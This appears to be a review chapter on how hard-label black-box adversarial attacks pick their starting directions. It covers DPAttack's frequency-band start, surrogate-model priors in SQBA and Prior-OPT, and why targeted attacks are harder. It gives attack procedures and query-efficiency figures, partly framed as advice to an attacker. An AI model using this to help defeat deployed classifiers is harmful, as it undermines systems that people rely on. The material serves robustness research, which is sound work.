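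A direction tailored to one model can do better on that model. Putting all the noise into ResNet-50's most sensitive band raised success on that model by 8.5 percentage points at 50 queries and 5 points at 500, but the same approach lowered success by 21 points on a vision transformer it wasn't tailored to. A hard-label attacker also can't measure the model's loss to find the most sensitive band, but can compute the band variances from the source image.

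### How DPAttack builds its direction

The procedure has five steps:

1. Convert the source image to luminance and chrominance, cut it into w × w blocks and transform each block.
2. For each band, compute the standard deviation of its weights across the blocks.
3. Add random noise to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and that band's standard deviation.
4. Reverse the transform to get a noisy image x′.
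5. Set d = sign(x′ − x), with +1 wherever the two values are equal.

A row of eight grey values, split into blocks of two, might be (0.2, 0.2), (0.4, 0.5), (0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.5). A block (a, b) has the weights (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Across the four blocks, the standard deviation is 0.30 for the first weight and 0.05 for the second, so the noise is six times stronger in the first band. If a block's two noise values are p and q, its pixel values change by (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2. These changes have opposite signs when |q| > |p|, which happens in about 10% of blocks. It would happen in half of them if the noise were equally strong in both bands.

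Most photographs vary more between blocks than within them, so DPAttack's direction consists largely of patches with a uniform sign. The source image affects the direction only through its band variances, and only their relative sizes matter because step 5 discards the strength of the noise. The variances contain no information about where edges and shapes lie, which Liu and colleagues suggest may limit the method's use in targeted attacks.

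### Choosing the block size

The best block size depends on the model. On ImageNet it was 4 for ViT-B-32 and 16 for the adversarially trained WideResNet-50, and on CIFAR-10 it was 2 for a ResNet-18. DPAttack can therefore generate one direction per block size and compare them by querying each at the same strength. If any succeed, it drops the ones that failed and lowers the strength, and if all fail, it raises the strength.

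Suppose four block sizes give boundary distances of 0.06, 0.07, 0.11 and 0.20. All four succeed at strengths 0.5 and 0.25, three succeed at 0.125, and only the first of those three succeeds at 0.0625. Finding the block size with the smallest distance takes 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 15 queries, compared with about 80 for four separate binary searches at 20 queries each. Liu and colleagues report an average of about 15 queries on standard models and 25 on adversarially trained ones.

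DPAttack then compares the winner with a direction made from randomly coloured squares, which takes about 13 queries on average, and starts from whichever has the shorter boundary distance. Selecting a good direction therefore takes queries, even though the first direction needs none. On ResNet-50, a version with a fixed block size succeeded on 37% of images within 10 queries at an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.05. The version that chooses the block size for each image had no successes within 5 queries, but reached 55% by 50 queries. The fixed version's figure is slightly too favourable because Liu and colleagues picked the block size with the highest average success rate and did not count the queries this took.

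### The alignment theorem

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect a good start. Write u for the signs of the loss gradient at the source image, which show whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The alignment of a direction d is d·u/n. It is 1 if all the signs agree and 0 if half of them do. The theorem gives the bound

expected alignment of d ≥ γ − ε > 0,

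where γ is the average of (2/π)·arcsin ρᵢ over all pixel values. Here ρᵢ is the correlation, at pixel value i, between DPAttack's noise and a random stand-in for the gradient whose strength in each band matches the measured sensitivity. The error term ε covers the mismatch between this stand-in and the true gradient. The arcsine comes from a standard result on the signs of two correlated normal variables. If every ρᵢ were 0.1, γ would be 0.064, meaning that 53.2% of the signs agree.

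The theorem rests on two main assumptions:

- The noise and the stand-in are jointly normal, and their correlation is positive on average across the bands.
- The stand-in is close enough to the true gradient that ε is smaller than γ.

A hard-label attacker can check neither, because both depend on the gradient.

The first assumption also conflicts with the procedure. Step 3 draws the noise without using any information about the gradient, so each draw is as likely as its opposite. Their alignments with the gradient cancel, so the expected alignment is zero, as it is for ordinary noise, even if the noise and the gradient are strong in the same bands.

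Matching the bands can still help, for the same reason as restricting an attack to a sensitive region of the image: it makes large alignments more common in both directions. Suppose the noise uses only a sixty-fourth of the frequency weights, and these hold half of the boundary normal's squared length. Before taking signs, the noise's cosine with the normal is then typically √0.5 × √64 ≈ 5.7 times as large in magnitude as that of unrestricted noise, but half of the draws point away from the boundary.

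If the classifier had a single flat boundary, those draws would never reach it. A real classifier has boundaries on many sides, and DPAttack compares several directions and keeps the one with the nearest boundary, which favours draws that happen to point the right way. This selection could also explain why Liu and colleagues measured a higher cosine with the gradient's signs for their start than for the alternatives.

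### Boundary distances on ResNet-50

The measured distances are better evidence than the theorem. These are the medians on ResNet-50:

| Start | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.341 | 46.7 |
| Uniform noise | 0.318 | 48.6 |
| Random image of another class | 0.364 | 54.2 |
| ADBA's start | 0.339 | 121.2 |
| Coloured squares | 0.083 | 32.1 |
| Alternating segments | 0.072 | 27.2 |
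| Band variances | 0.069 | 26.1 |

The band-variance start is about five times closer than Gaussian noise in the ℓ∞ norm, but only 1.8 times closer in the ℓ2 norm. Part of the fivefold gain comes from using signs, because the Gaussian start changes some pixel values much more than others, which increases its ℓ∞ distance. Signs alone aren't enough, though, since ADBA's start of all +1s is no closer than noise in the ℓ∞ norm.

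The most informative comparison is with the alternating segments, a direction that switches between +1 and −1 at regular intervals and uses nothing from the source image. Its median distance is only 4% longer, so most of the gain on ResNet-50 seems to come from having patches of uniform sign, whatever the image's statistics. That would also explain why the start works so well on a model whose luminance sensitivity doesn't follow those statistics. The band variances do make the start more reliable, with a mean distance of 0.078 compared with 0.108 for the segments.

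Liu and colleagues also report a higher "curvature" at their start, with a median of 54,743 against 49,404 for Gaussian noise, and take it as a sign of faster refinement. They define curvature as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This measures how sharply the loss bends, which can differ greatly from how sharply the boundary bends. For example, a linear classifier with two classes has a flat boundary, but the largest eigenvalue there is ‖w‖²/4, where w is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. Multiplying both scores by 10 makes this eigenvalue a hundred times larger without changing any label. The paper also lists high boundary curvature among the reasons targeted attacks are hard, so the higher value is not evidence of faster refinement.

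### When a closer start helps

DPAttack changes the refinement as well as the start. ADBA's block-flipping search divides the list of pixel values at fixed midpoints, which suits a uniform start but can break up the patches in a structured start.

Suppose eight pixel values matter equally, the best direction is all +1s, and the starting direction is (+, +, +, −, −, −, −, +). Flipping the second half corrects three signs but makes one wrong. The two remaining errors, at positions 4 and 8, lie in different blocks, and the attack can't correct them until its blocks have shrunk to single values. Flipping the four consecutive minus signs together in the starting direction would have corrected every error.

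DPAttack's search, Pattern-Driven Optimization, sorts the pixel values so that the −1s come before the +1s, divides them into runs of neighbouring values, and flips groups of runs, using smaller groups as it proceeds. With w = 8, the start has about 11,000 runs, far too many to test one by one on a small budget, but because of the sorting, even large groups have mostly uniform signs.

Liu and colleagues tested combinations of start and search on 200 images per model. These are the success rates at 500 queries:

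| Start | ViT, ADBA's search | ViT, DPAttack's search | Robust WideResNet, ADBA's search | Robust WideResNet, DPAttack's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 52.5% | 70.5% | 16.5% | 42.0% |
| Random image | 76.5% | 76.0% | 36.5% | 43.0% |
| All +1s | 75.5% | 75.5% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Alternating segments | 63.5% | 82.5% | 27.5% | 44.0% |
| Coloured squares | 75.5% | 81.5% | 35.0% | 48.0% |
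| Band variances | 75.5% | 85.5% | 28.5% | 47.0% |
| DPAttack's full selection | 77.0% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On the vision transformer with ADBA's search, the band-variance start did no better than all +1s and succeeded on two fewer images than a random image start. With DPAttack's search, it was 9.5 points ahead of the random image. Switching to DPAttack's search helped the alternating segments even more, by 19 points, but did not improve results for the random image or all +1s. At this budget, a structured start helped only when the search could use its structure.

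At smaller budgets, the start helps by itself. Combining the paper's ablations with its main results for ViT-B-32 gives these success rates, where "DPAttack's start" means the full selection with a fixed block size:

| Queries | All +1s, ADBA's search | DPAttack's start, ADBA's search | DPAttack's start and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| 50 | 17.0% | 29.5% | 30.0% |
| 100 | 35.5% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
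| 200 | 52.5% | 58.0% | 64.5% |
| 300 | 63.5% | 63.5% | 74.5% |
| 500 | 75.5% | 77.0% | 85.5% |
| 1,000 | 85.5% | 84.5% | 89.5% |
| 3,000 | 97.5% | 94.5% | 98.0% |

Up to 100 queries, almost all of the lead comes from the starting direction, and changing the search makes little difference. With ADBA's search, that lead disappears by 300 queries. The new search matters most between 200 and 500 queries, after the attack has finished with the images that needed little or no refinement.

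The results were less favourable on the adversarially trained WideResNet. With ADBA's search, the band-variance start was 16.5 points worse than all +1s. Poorly matched image statistics can't fully explain this, because the alternating segments don't use them and did just as badly. With DPAttack's search, all the starts finished between 42.0% and 50.5%, too close to rank reliably when each rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The query budget for this model is also uncertain, because the paper's main results give the same rates, 45.0% for ADBA and 50.5% for DPAttack, at 1,000 queries.

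The sorting may explain why the starts finished so close together. The search begins with two groups, one containing roughly all the −1s and the other roughly all the +1s. Flipping the first group therefore produces nearly all +1s, whatever the start was. If the code follows this description, an attack that begins with a poor direction can switch to nearly the same start as ADBA within a few queries. That would explain why Gaussian noise rose from 16.5% to 42.0%, just below the 45.0% for all +1s.

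Liu and colleagues write that replacing the band-variance start severely lowers the success rate. With DPAttack's search on the vision transformer, this holds for noise, random images and all +1s, but the alternating segments and coloured squares came within 4 points of the band-variance start. Coloured squares did slightly better than the band-variance start on the adversarially trained model. On six other ImageNet architectures, the version of DPAttack that chooses its block size for each image led ADBA by 8 to 44.5 points at 50 queries. At 500 queries, it ranged from 15.5 points ahead on SwinV2-T to 4.5 points behind on ConvNeXt-Base.

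### Starting points for text classifiers

A hard-label attack on a text classifier needs another way to start, because text has no pixel values to shift and no straight line between two inputs. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) replaces words with random synonyms, one at a time, until the label changes or it has replaced 30% of the words. Each synonym must be among the 50 closest to the original word and be the same part of speech.

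The attack then restores original words while the label stays wrong, starting with those that bring the text closest in meaning to the original. This step serves the same purpose as binary search in an image attack and resembles PAR's removal of unnecessary noise. It also makes the remaining search much smaller. With 50 synonyms plus the original word at each position, going from six replaced words to three cuts the number of combinations from about 18 billion (51⁶) to 132,651 (51³). A genetic algorithm, which recombines and alters the best candidates, then looks for the adversarial text closest in meaning to the original. Maheshwary and colleagues write that restoring words first speeds up this search and keeps it from settling in local optima.

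## Starting points taken from surrogate models and earlier attacks

A perturbation made for one model or image sometimes works on another, which researchers call transfer. Copy-and-paste uses a surrogate's saliency maps to choose which patches to paste, but a surrogate can also supply the whole starting direction. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate, which requires no queries to the attacked model, and then searches along the resulting direction for the attacked model's boundary.

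Transfer is unreliable by itself. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) stresses that transfer-based attacks are not guaranteed to succeed on the attacked model. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a 2021 study in which Katzir and Elovici found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given adversarial example would fool an unseen model. A hard-label attacker doesn't need to predict this, because they can test the example on the attacked model with one query.

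### Why a failed perturbation can still be a good start

A perturbation that is too small to fool the attacked model may still point in a useful direction. In the earlier example of a flat boundary at distance δ = 0.5 from the source image, a walk in the surrogate's direction meets the boundary at distance 0.5/α, where α is the cosine between that direction and the boundary's normal. If α is 0.1, the distance is 5, so a perturbation of size 2 would fail, but the attacker could scale it by 2.5 to get a starting point. A typical random direction meets the same boundary at 194, so even a poor surrogate with α = 0.02 gives a much closer start, at 25. If α is negative, the attacker needs another start.

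Published transfer rates are a poor guide to α. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that tests often allow untargeted perturbations of up to 16/255 per pixel value, which can damage an image enough to lower many models' accuracy even if the models share no adversarial direction. At 224 × 224, changing every value by that amount gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 24. An attacker choosing a surrogate for starting points would learn more from the distance to the attacked model's boundary along the surrogate's directions.

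### Reusing perturbations from other images

In *Initializing Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Using Known Perturbations*, Mathur starts Sign-OPT along perturbations already found for other images instead of random directions. This needs no surrogate model, and Mathur reports a significant drop in the initial distortion on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

A linear classifier shows why reusing a perturbation from an earlier attack can work. Its boundary between "cat" and "dog" has the same normal everywhere, so the smallest perturbation that changes one image's classification from "cat" to "dog" points in the best direction for every other image classified as "cat". The same perturbation moves an image classified as "dog" further from the boundary. Neural networks are not linear, but the example suggests trying perturbations from images of the same class first.

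The reported gain is a shorter starting distance, which does not establish that the final perturbation is smaller. On Xiao and colleagues' MNIST image, the choice of start changed Sign-OPT's final perturbation by at most 14%. If that image is typical, a closer start on MNIST mainly saves queries. This saving is most useful to someone attacking many images, who collects perturbations from earlier attacks and could screen each one with a single query, as Reza and colleagues do with reference images.

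### The small-query attack

Park, Miller and McLaughlin's *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* presents SQBA, which uses a surrogate model twice, once to find the starting point. SQBA computes the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the source image, keeps only the signs, and runs a binary search along that direction on the attacked model to find a boundary point, where the attack starts. The pseudocode has no alternative for images where this direction never leads to a wrong label.

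Refinement needs different gradients because it has to move sideways along the boundary. A gradient parallel to the line from the source image to the adversarial example only moves the attack towards or away from the source. Park and colleagues found that the surrogate's gradient is nearly parallel to this line close to the source, but nearly perpendicular from about a fifth of the way along. In each round, SQBA therefore computes the surrogate's gradient at several points beyond the first fifth and chooses the gradient that allows the smallest perturbation. When its steps become very short, which suggests a local minimum, it stops using the surrogate and estimates the boundary's normal from random samples, as HopSkipJump does.

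The table shows untargeted success rates on VGG-16 for images from 100 ImageNet classes. SQBA and the Biased Boundary Attack (Brunner et al.) both used a ResNet-18 surrogate.

| Attack | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 2.2% | 24.0% | 40.8% |
| Sign-OPT | 11.4% | 14.4% | 15.7% |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 6.3% | 22.7% | 40.6% |
| SQBA | 65.5% | 73.3% | 80.9% |

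An attack succeeded if the perturbation's ℓ2 norm was at most 10% of the source image's. For an image whose values have a root mean square of 0.5, this allows a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per value, which is as lenient as the threshold in the copy-and-paste test.

SQBA had four-fifths of its successes within the first 100 queries, so the start probably accounts for most of them. Comparison with the Biased Boundary Attack also suggests this, because that attack uses the surrogate's gradients during refinement but began from random noise in this test. However, the two attacks also refine differently, and 100 queries are enough for SQBA to do some refinement, so this evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the start.

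### Surrogate gradients in ray search

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, separate the two uses more clearly. For untargeted attacks, they compare starting from the best of 100 random directions with starting from the direction of an adversarial example made by projected gradient descent (PGD) on the surrogate.

Whichever start it uses, the attack then refines the direction d in rounds:

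1. Find where d crosses the surrogate's boundary, and compute there how the surrogate's score margin changes as d turns. This gives the prior, a guess at how to turn d.
2. Draw random directions and make them perpendicular to the prior and to each other.
3. Test each random direction on the attacked model with one query, as Sign-OPT does.
4. Combine the answers with the prior and turn d accordingly.

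The first of two versions, Prior-Sign-OPT, treats the prior like one more random direction, with a single query and the same weight. The second, Prior-OPT, merges the random directions into one, then uses binary searches to measure how much g changes along the merged direction and along the prior, so a misleading prior gets little weight.

Ma and colleagues derive how accurate the combined estimate is. With one prior, q directions in total and n pixel values, the average squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient of g is

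α² + (1 − α²) × (2(q − 2)/π + 1)/(n − 1),

where α is now the prior's own cosine with that gradient. For a 224 × 224 image and q = 200, random directions alone give a root-mean-square cosine of 0.029. Adding a prior with α = 0.1 raises it to 0.104, which would otherwise take about 2,560 random directions. An attack that gains this much in every round can make up for a poor start quickly.

### Separating the start from the refinement

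On ResNet-101 with a ResNet-50 surrogate, plain Sign-OPT had a mean ℓ2 perturbation of 37.2 after 1,000 queries. Prior-Sign-OPT reached 34.2 when it used the surrogate only in refinement, and 5.4 when it also started from PGD, so nearly all of the benefit at this budget came from the start. After 10,000 queries, the three means were 4.8, 3.0 and 2.0, and using the surrogate in refinement had contributed more than the start. The comparison doesn't include plain Sign-OPT from the PGD start, so it doesn't show the effect of the start alone.

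With Prior-OPT, the benefit of the PGD start fades faster. These are its mean ℓ2 perturbations from each start:

| Attacked model | Surrogate | Random, 1,000 | PGD, 1,000 | Random, 5,000 | PGD, 5,000 | Random, 10,000 | PGD, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | 18.4 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| ViT | ConViT | 26.6 | 8.7 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| ViT | ResNet-50 | 42.8 | 29.1 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
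| Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 49.3 | 22.9 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Part of the gap at 1,000 queries comes from the random start's own cost, since comparing 100 directions takes at least 100 queries.

Other attacks kept more of the advantage. On ResNet-101, the PGD start lowered the Biased Boundary Attack's mean after 10,000 queries by 45% (from 7.3 to 4.0), compared with 2% for Prior-OPT. It lowered SQBA's mean by 17%, although SQBA already starts from a surrogate gradient. PGD takes many gradient steps, but the extra steps use no queries to the target model because they all run on the surrogate.

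On Inception-v4, the PGD start was behind the random start from 4,000 queries onwards, apparently because transfer worked well for most images but left a minority with much larger perturbations. At 1,000 queries, 64.7% of attacks from the PGD start had a perturbation below the success threshold of 16.4, but the mean over all images was 22.9, so the remaining attacks must have averaged at least 34. By 3,000 queries, the random start had the higher success rate, 86.6% compared with 84.1%.

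An attacker could guard against this by testing a few random directions at the PGD direction's boundary distance and switching to one that is already adversarial there. This would catch cases where the surrogate's direction crosses the boundary unusually far away, but not cases where it leads to a poor local minimum.

### When the surrogate is a bad match

The two ViT rows in the table show how much the choice of surrogate matters. ConViT is a transformer with some of the built-in structure of a convolutional network, and ResNet-50 is purely convolutional. With the PGD start and 1,000 queries, the mean perturbation was 8.7 with the ConViT surrogate and 29.1 with ResNet-50. From random starts, Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 gradients ended at 5.2 after 10,000 queries, worse than the 4.6 that plain Sign-OPT reached without a surrogate.

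However, a similar architecture does not guarantee good transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports weak transfer between models of the same architecture when only one of them is robust, and stronger transfer between robust models with different architectures. SQBA's results fit this. With an ordinary GoogLeNet surrogate and 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, it beat HopSkipJump by 79.2% to 60.5% on a standard ResNet-18, but only by 22.5% to 22.1% on an adversarially trained one.

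Adversarially trained surrogates may provide better starting directions than standard ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that their perturbations transferred better, both between convolutional networks and transformers and within each family. An attacker choosing a surrogate should therefore consider how it was trained as well as its architecture. If no suitable model is available, the attacker can use a start that doesn't need one, such as DPAttack's, which Liu and colleagues build from the source image's statistics.

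Surrogates seem to help even when their training data differs from the target's. Ma and colleagues attacked CLIP, a model trained on image–text pairs from the internet, using surrogates trained on ImageNet. After 10,000 queries, plain Sign-OPT had a mean perturbation of 35.7. Prior-OPT reached 18.2 with ResNet-50, 14.4 with ConViT and 5.7 with five surrogates together. These runs used the surrogates only in refinement, so they don't show that a PGD start would transfer equally well. Ma and colleagues also selected images that CLIP and all five surrogates classified correctly, which may have favoured agreement between the models.

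### Why surrogates help targeted attacks less

SQBA's experiments and the PGD start cover only untargeted attacks. Ma and colleagues start targeted attacks from an image of the target class and use surrogates only to refine it. Xu and colleagues do the same in PARS-OPT, a successor to Ma and colleagues' method that adds momentum.

Even in refinement, the gains are much smaller. The table gives mean ℓ2 perturbations on ViT, with ResNet-50 and ConViT as surrogates and without the PGD start:

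| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT, no surrogate | 25.3 | 4.6 | 41.9 | 13.9 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 23.9 | 4.0 | 38.4 | 12.2 |
| Prior-OPT | 11.3 | 3.6 | 40.0 | 17.1 |

After 2,000 queries, Prior-OPT had cut the untargeted perturbation by 55% and the targeted one by less than 5%. By 10,000 queries, it did worse on targeted attacks than Sign-OPT did without a surrogate. Ma and colleagues suggest that when the priors are poor, they don't help enough to justify the queries Prior-OPT uses on their binary searches.

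The priors are poor partly because the target class occupies different regions in the two models. Swaminathan and Akgün describe its decision region as narrow, so a direction that reaches it on the attacked model can easily miss it on the surrogate. The surrogate's boundary distance is then infinite and has no gradient. Ma and colleagues substitute another label that the surrogate assigns along that direction, but the resulting gradient describes the boundary of a different class.

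A surrogate can still speed up the early part of a targeted attack. In a test on GC ViT, another transformer, Ma and colleagues removed the random directions from Prior-Sign-OPT, leaving only the two surrogates. After 1,000 queries the mean perturbation was 41.5, compared with 53.0 for Sign-OPT. The surrogate-only attack then stalled at 37.8, while Sign-OPT reached 13.2 by 20,000 queries. Sign-OPT needs about 2,100 queries to reach 41.5, so an attacker who used the surrogates for the first 1,000 queries and then switched to random directions might save about 1,100 queries. SQBA makes this kind of switch in untargeted attacks.

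The attacker could also take the first targeted direction from a surrogate, but its success may depend heavily on the target class. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tested targeted transfer from CLIP to seven CIFAR-100 classifiers. On a ResNet, 95.3% of attacks succeeded when the target was "bicycle" and only 14.6% when it was "road". The averages over all seven models were 93.6% and 40.5%. The paper's explanation is that models recognise some classes by colours or other low-frequency features, which are hard to imitate with adversarial perturbations. For a class like "road", an ordinary reference image may be the better start, since it already has those features and the target label.

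## Why the starting point matters differently in targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack accepts every region that a targeted attack accepts, plus all the other wrong classes. Write A_t for the set of images that the classifier labels t. A targeted attack must reach one such set, while an untargeted attack may end anywhere in the union of A_t over all wrong labels t. Along any direction d, the untargeted boundary distance is therefore the smallest of the targeted ones:

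g(d) for any wrong label = the minimum over t of g(d) for target t.

The distance from an input to the nearest wrong class can never exceed its distance to one chosen target class. A valid starting point for a targeted attack is also valid for an untargeted one, but the reverse is usually not true.

### An example with three classes

Put the source image at the origin of a plane, and let the classifier score a point (u, v) as 0 for class A, u − 1 for class B and v − 2 for class C. The source has the label A. These are the boundary distances along four directions:

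| Direction | Any wrong label | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | never |
| (0, 1) | 2 | never | 2 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 5 |
| (−1, 0) | never | never | never |

The third direction passes through B before reaching C, so an attacker who needs C has to go three times as far. Of all directions in the plane, 75% reach some wrong label, 43% reach B and 38% reach C.

Two measurements on ResNet-50 show a similar difference for real images. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports a median distance of 54 to the first wrong label when moving towards a random image of another class. Reza and colleagues moved towards a random image of the target class and reached that class at a distance of about 85. The two tests used different images, so the gap is only approximate.

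Liu and colleagues, who introduced qFool, say it is almost impossible to get a specific label by adding random noise. Even sign directions taken from target-class images reached the target class only about 10% of the time in *GuidedRay*'s ImageNet scan.

The union argument explains why targeted attacks start farther away, but it does not show that their final result depends more on the start. In the three-class example, the untargeted attack depends more on it. That attack has two local minima, at distance 1 on the boundary with B and at distance 2 on the boundary with C, and if it starts along (0, 1) it ends at the second. An attack aimed at C has a single minimum, at distance 2, and can reach it from every direction that meets C.

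The same holds for any classifier with linear scores. Each class occupies a convex region, and the distance from a point to a convex region has no local minimum other than the global one. An untargeted attack can end in any of several such regions. Their union is generally not convex, so the distance to it can have many local minima. If targeted attacks are more sensitive to their starting points in practice, it must be because the target regions of real networks are not convex or because the attacks run out of queries.

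### Narrow regions and curved boundaries

Reza and colleagues examined these shapes using five random images for untargeted attacks and five random pairs of source and target images for targeted ones. For each, they found a first boundary point, estimated the boundary's normal there with 400 queries, and plotted the boundary in the plane that contains the source image, the boundary point and the estimated normal. The boundary has low curvature in the untargeted plots but bends sharply around a narrow region with the target label in the targeted ones.

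A simple curve from the appendix of their paper shows why this matters. Put the source at the origin and let the boundary be

y = x²/(4p) + h,

with acceptable labels above it. The closest boundary point is straight up, at distance h, and a larger p means a flatter boundary. A direction at an angle φ from straight up reaches the region only if

tan φ ≤ √(p/h).

If p is 100h, directions up to 84° away still reach it. If p is h/4, the limit is 27°, and in a space with thousands of dimensions almost no random direction is that close to a given one.

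Curvature also affects whether refinement improves a start. Untargeted qFool walks from the source image along the boundary normal estimated at the start. With h = 1 and an exact estimate, this step finds the smallest perturbation, 1, if the boundary is flat. With p = 1, it reduces the distance of a start at x = 0.5 from 1.17 to 1.05. With p = 1/4, where the boundary is more curved, the walk for a start at the same x never meets the boundary. For a start closer to the best point, at x = 0.2, the walk does meet the boundary, but the step increases the distance from 1.06 to 1.35.

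Attacks for strongly curved boundaries therefore take smaller steps. Liu and colleagues could not use the untargeted procedure in targeted attacks, so their targeted version steps slightly off the boundary along the estimated normal, searches for a new boundary point nearby, and repeats. Each step begins where the last one ended, so a bad start can influence many later steps. CGBA's semicircular search always finds a boundary point that is no farther from the original image, but Reza and colleagues show that on a sharply curved boundary this point can still be far from the best one.

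Swaminathan and Akgün also think boundary geometry is of little use early in a targeted attack, but for a different reason. They describe the region around the target image as wide, so an attack can move far towards the source without losing the label. They estimate normals only after the region narrows. This need not conflict with the plots, which show the region from its boundary, whereas a target image may lie deep inside.

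However, the plots do not isolate the effect of the attack's goal. Reza and colleagues start untargeted attacks from random noise and targeted attacks from an image of the target class, so the plotted boundary points probably lie at very different distances from the source. In the formula above, only the ratio p/h matters, so the same curve is effectively flatter for a closer source. Reza and colleagues make this point when they explain why CGBA, which suits flat boundaries, improves relative to CGBA-H as an attack proceeds.

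Their results fit that explanation for both goals. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, CGBA-H is slightly ahead at 1,000 queries and CGBA at 2,500. In targeted attacks, the lead changes between 5,000 and 7,500 queries on PreActResNet-18, a CIFAR-10 network, while CGBA-H is still ahead after 20,000 queries on ResNet-50. At least part of the difference in the plots may come from the distance at which each attack starts, because the better method would not change during an attack if the goal alone determined the curvature.

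### The gap in perturbation size

CGBA-H supports both goals, so its results allow a comparison with the same refinement method. These are its median ℓ2 perturbations:

| Dataset and model | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Targeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 20,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5.78 | 56.01 | 0.62 | 4.03 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 3.93 | 52.82 | 0.54 | 3.67 |
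| ImageNet, ViT | 8.35 | 42.52 | 0.83 | 4.83 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 0.44 | 1.26 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-40 | 0.54 | 2.69 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

On ResNet-50, the targeted perturbation is 9.7 times as large as the untargeted one after 1,000 queries and 6.5 times as large after 20,000. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, the final ratio is about 2. Reza and colleagues suggest that the target region is wider on CIFAR-10 because there are only ten classes. Another reason, from the union argument, is that an untargeted attacker on CIFAR-10 can use the closest of only nine wrong classes, compared with 999 on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 images also have about a fiftieth as many pixel values as the ImageNet images, so the number of classes is not the only difference.

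The starting point can't account for the whole gap. A randomly chosen class may be farther from the source image than the nearest wrong class, in which case even a perfect targeted attack would need a larger perturbation. One could estimate this part of the gap by running a strong white-box attack for both goals on the same images.

Distance from the source also explains only part of the difference, because the targeted attack is slower even from a similar distance. On ResNet-50, it needs 15,000 queries to reduce its perturbation to 5.63, roughly the size the untargeted attack reaches after 1,000. From there, the untargeted attack needs another 1,500 queries to cut its perturbation by more than half, to 2.67, while the targeted attack needs another 5,000 to cut its own by 28%.

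CGBA-H uses 30√t queries to estimate the normal in round t, so later rounds take more queries and late progress looks slower than it is. Ignoring the boundary searches, the untargeted attack completes about 11 rounds in those 1,500 queries and the targeted attack about 17 in its 5,000. The targeted attack makes less progress over more rounds, even though each round has a better estimate of the normal. Either the region around its current point is harder to search, or it is already close to the smallest perturbation it can reach for the target class. The medians don't distinguish between these explanations.

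### GuidedRay's gains for each goal

*GuidedRay* and RayS start differently but refine in almost the same way, using Ray Search. GuidedRay screens candidate directions before the search begins. For untargeted attacks, it makes these candidates by adding Gaussian noise to the source image, and it falls back to the direction of all +1s only if 50 candidates in a row fail.

At 1,000 queries on ImageNet, screening raised targeted success from 0 to 24.6%, while untargeted success was 67.6% for both attacks. On CIFAR-10, screening raised targeted success from 14.1% to 31.3% and untargeted success from 23.0% to 28.5%. The next table gives GuidedRay's lead over RayS in percentage points at each budget.

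| Dataset and goal | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 9.2 | 17.2 | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 6.2 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100, targeted | 2.3 | 4.7 | 19.5 | 27.4 |
| CIFAR-100, untargeted | 8.3 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 17.1 | 24.6 | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | −1.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.5 |

The difference depends on the query budget. On CIFAR-100, the untargeted lead is larger at 500 queries, the two are about equal at 1,000, and the targeted lead is 18 times as large at 5,000. The untargeted lead on both CIFAR datasets shrinks as the budget grows, which is expected if a better start only saves queries. The targeted lead keeps growing because many RayS attacks never find a direction to refine, and a larger budget does not help them much.

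Several differences between the two sets of experiments make the comparison less clean than it looks:

- The ℓ∞ threshold was 0.2 for targeted attacks on ImageNet and 0.03 for untargeted ones. On the CIFAR datasets it was 0.03 and 0.01. A looser threshold leaves less to refine, so success depends more on finding a first direction.
- GuidedRay had a reference image in the targeted experiments and RayS did not. In the untargeted experiments neither had one.
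- The targeted search for a direction could use the whole budget, while the untargeted search stopped after 50 candidates.

The second difference matters most on ImageNet. HopSkipJump, starting from the same reference image as GuidedRay, succeeded in 18.3% of targeted attacks at 1,000 queries. Much of GuidedRay's 24.6-point lead over RayS therefore comes from having any information about the target class, rather than from the quality of the screening.

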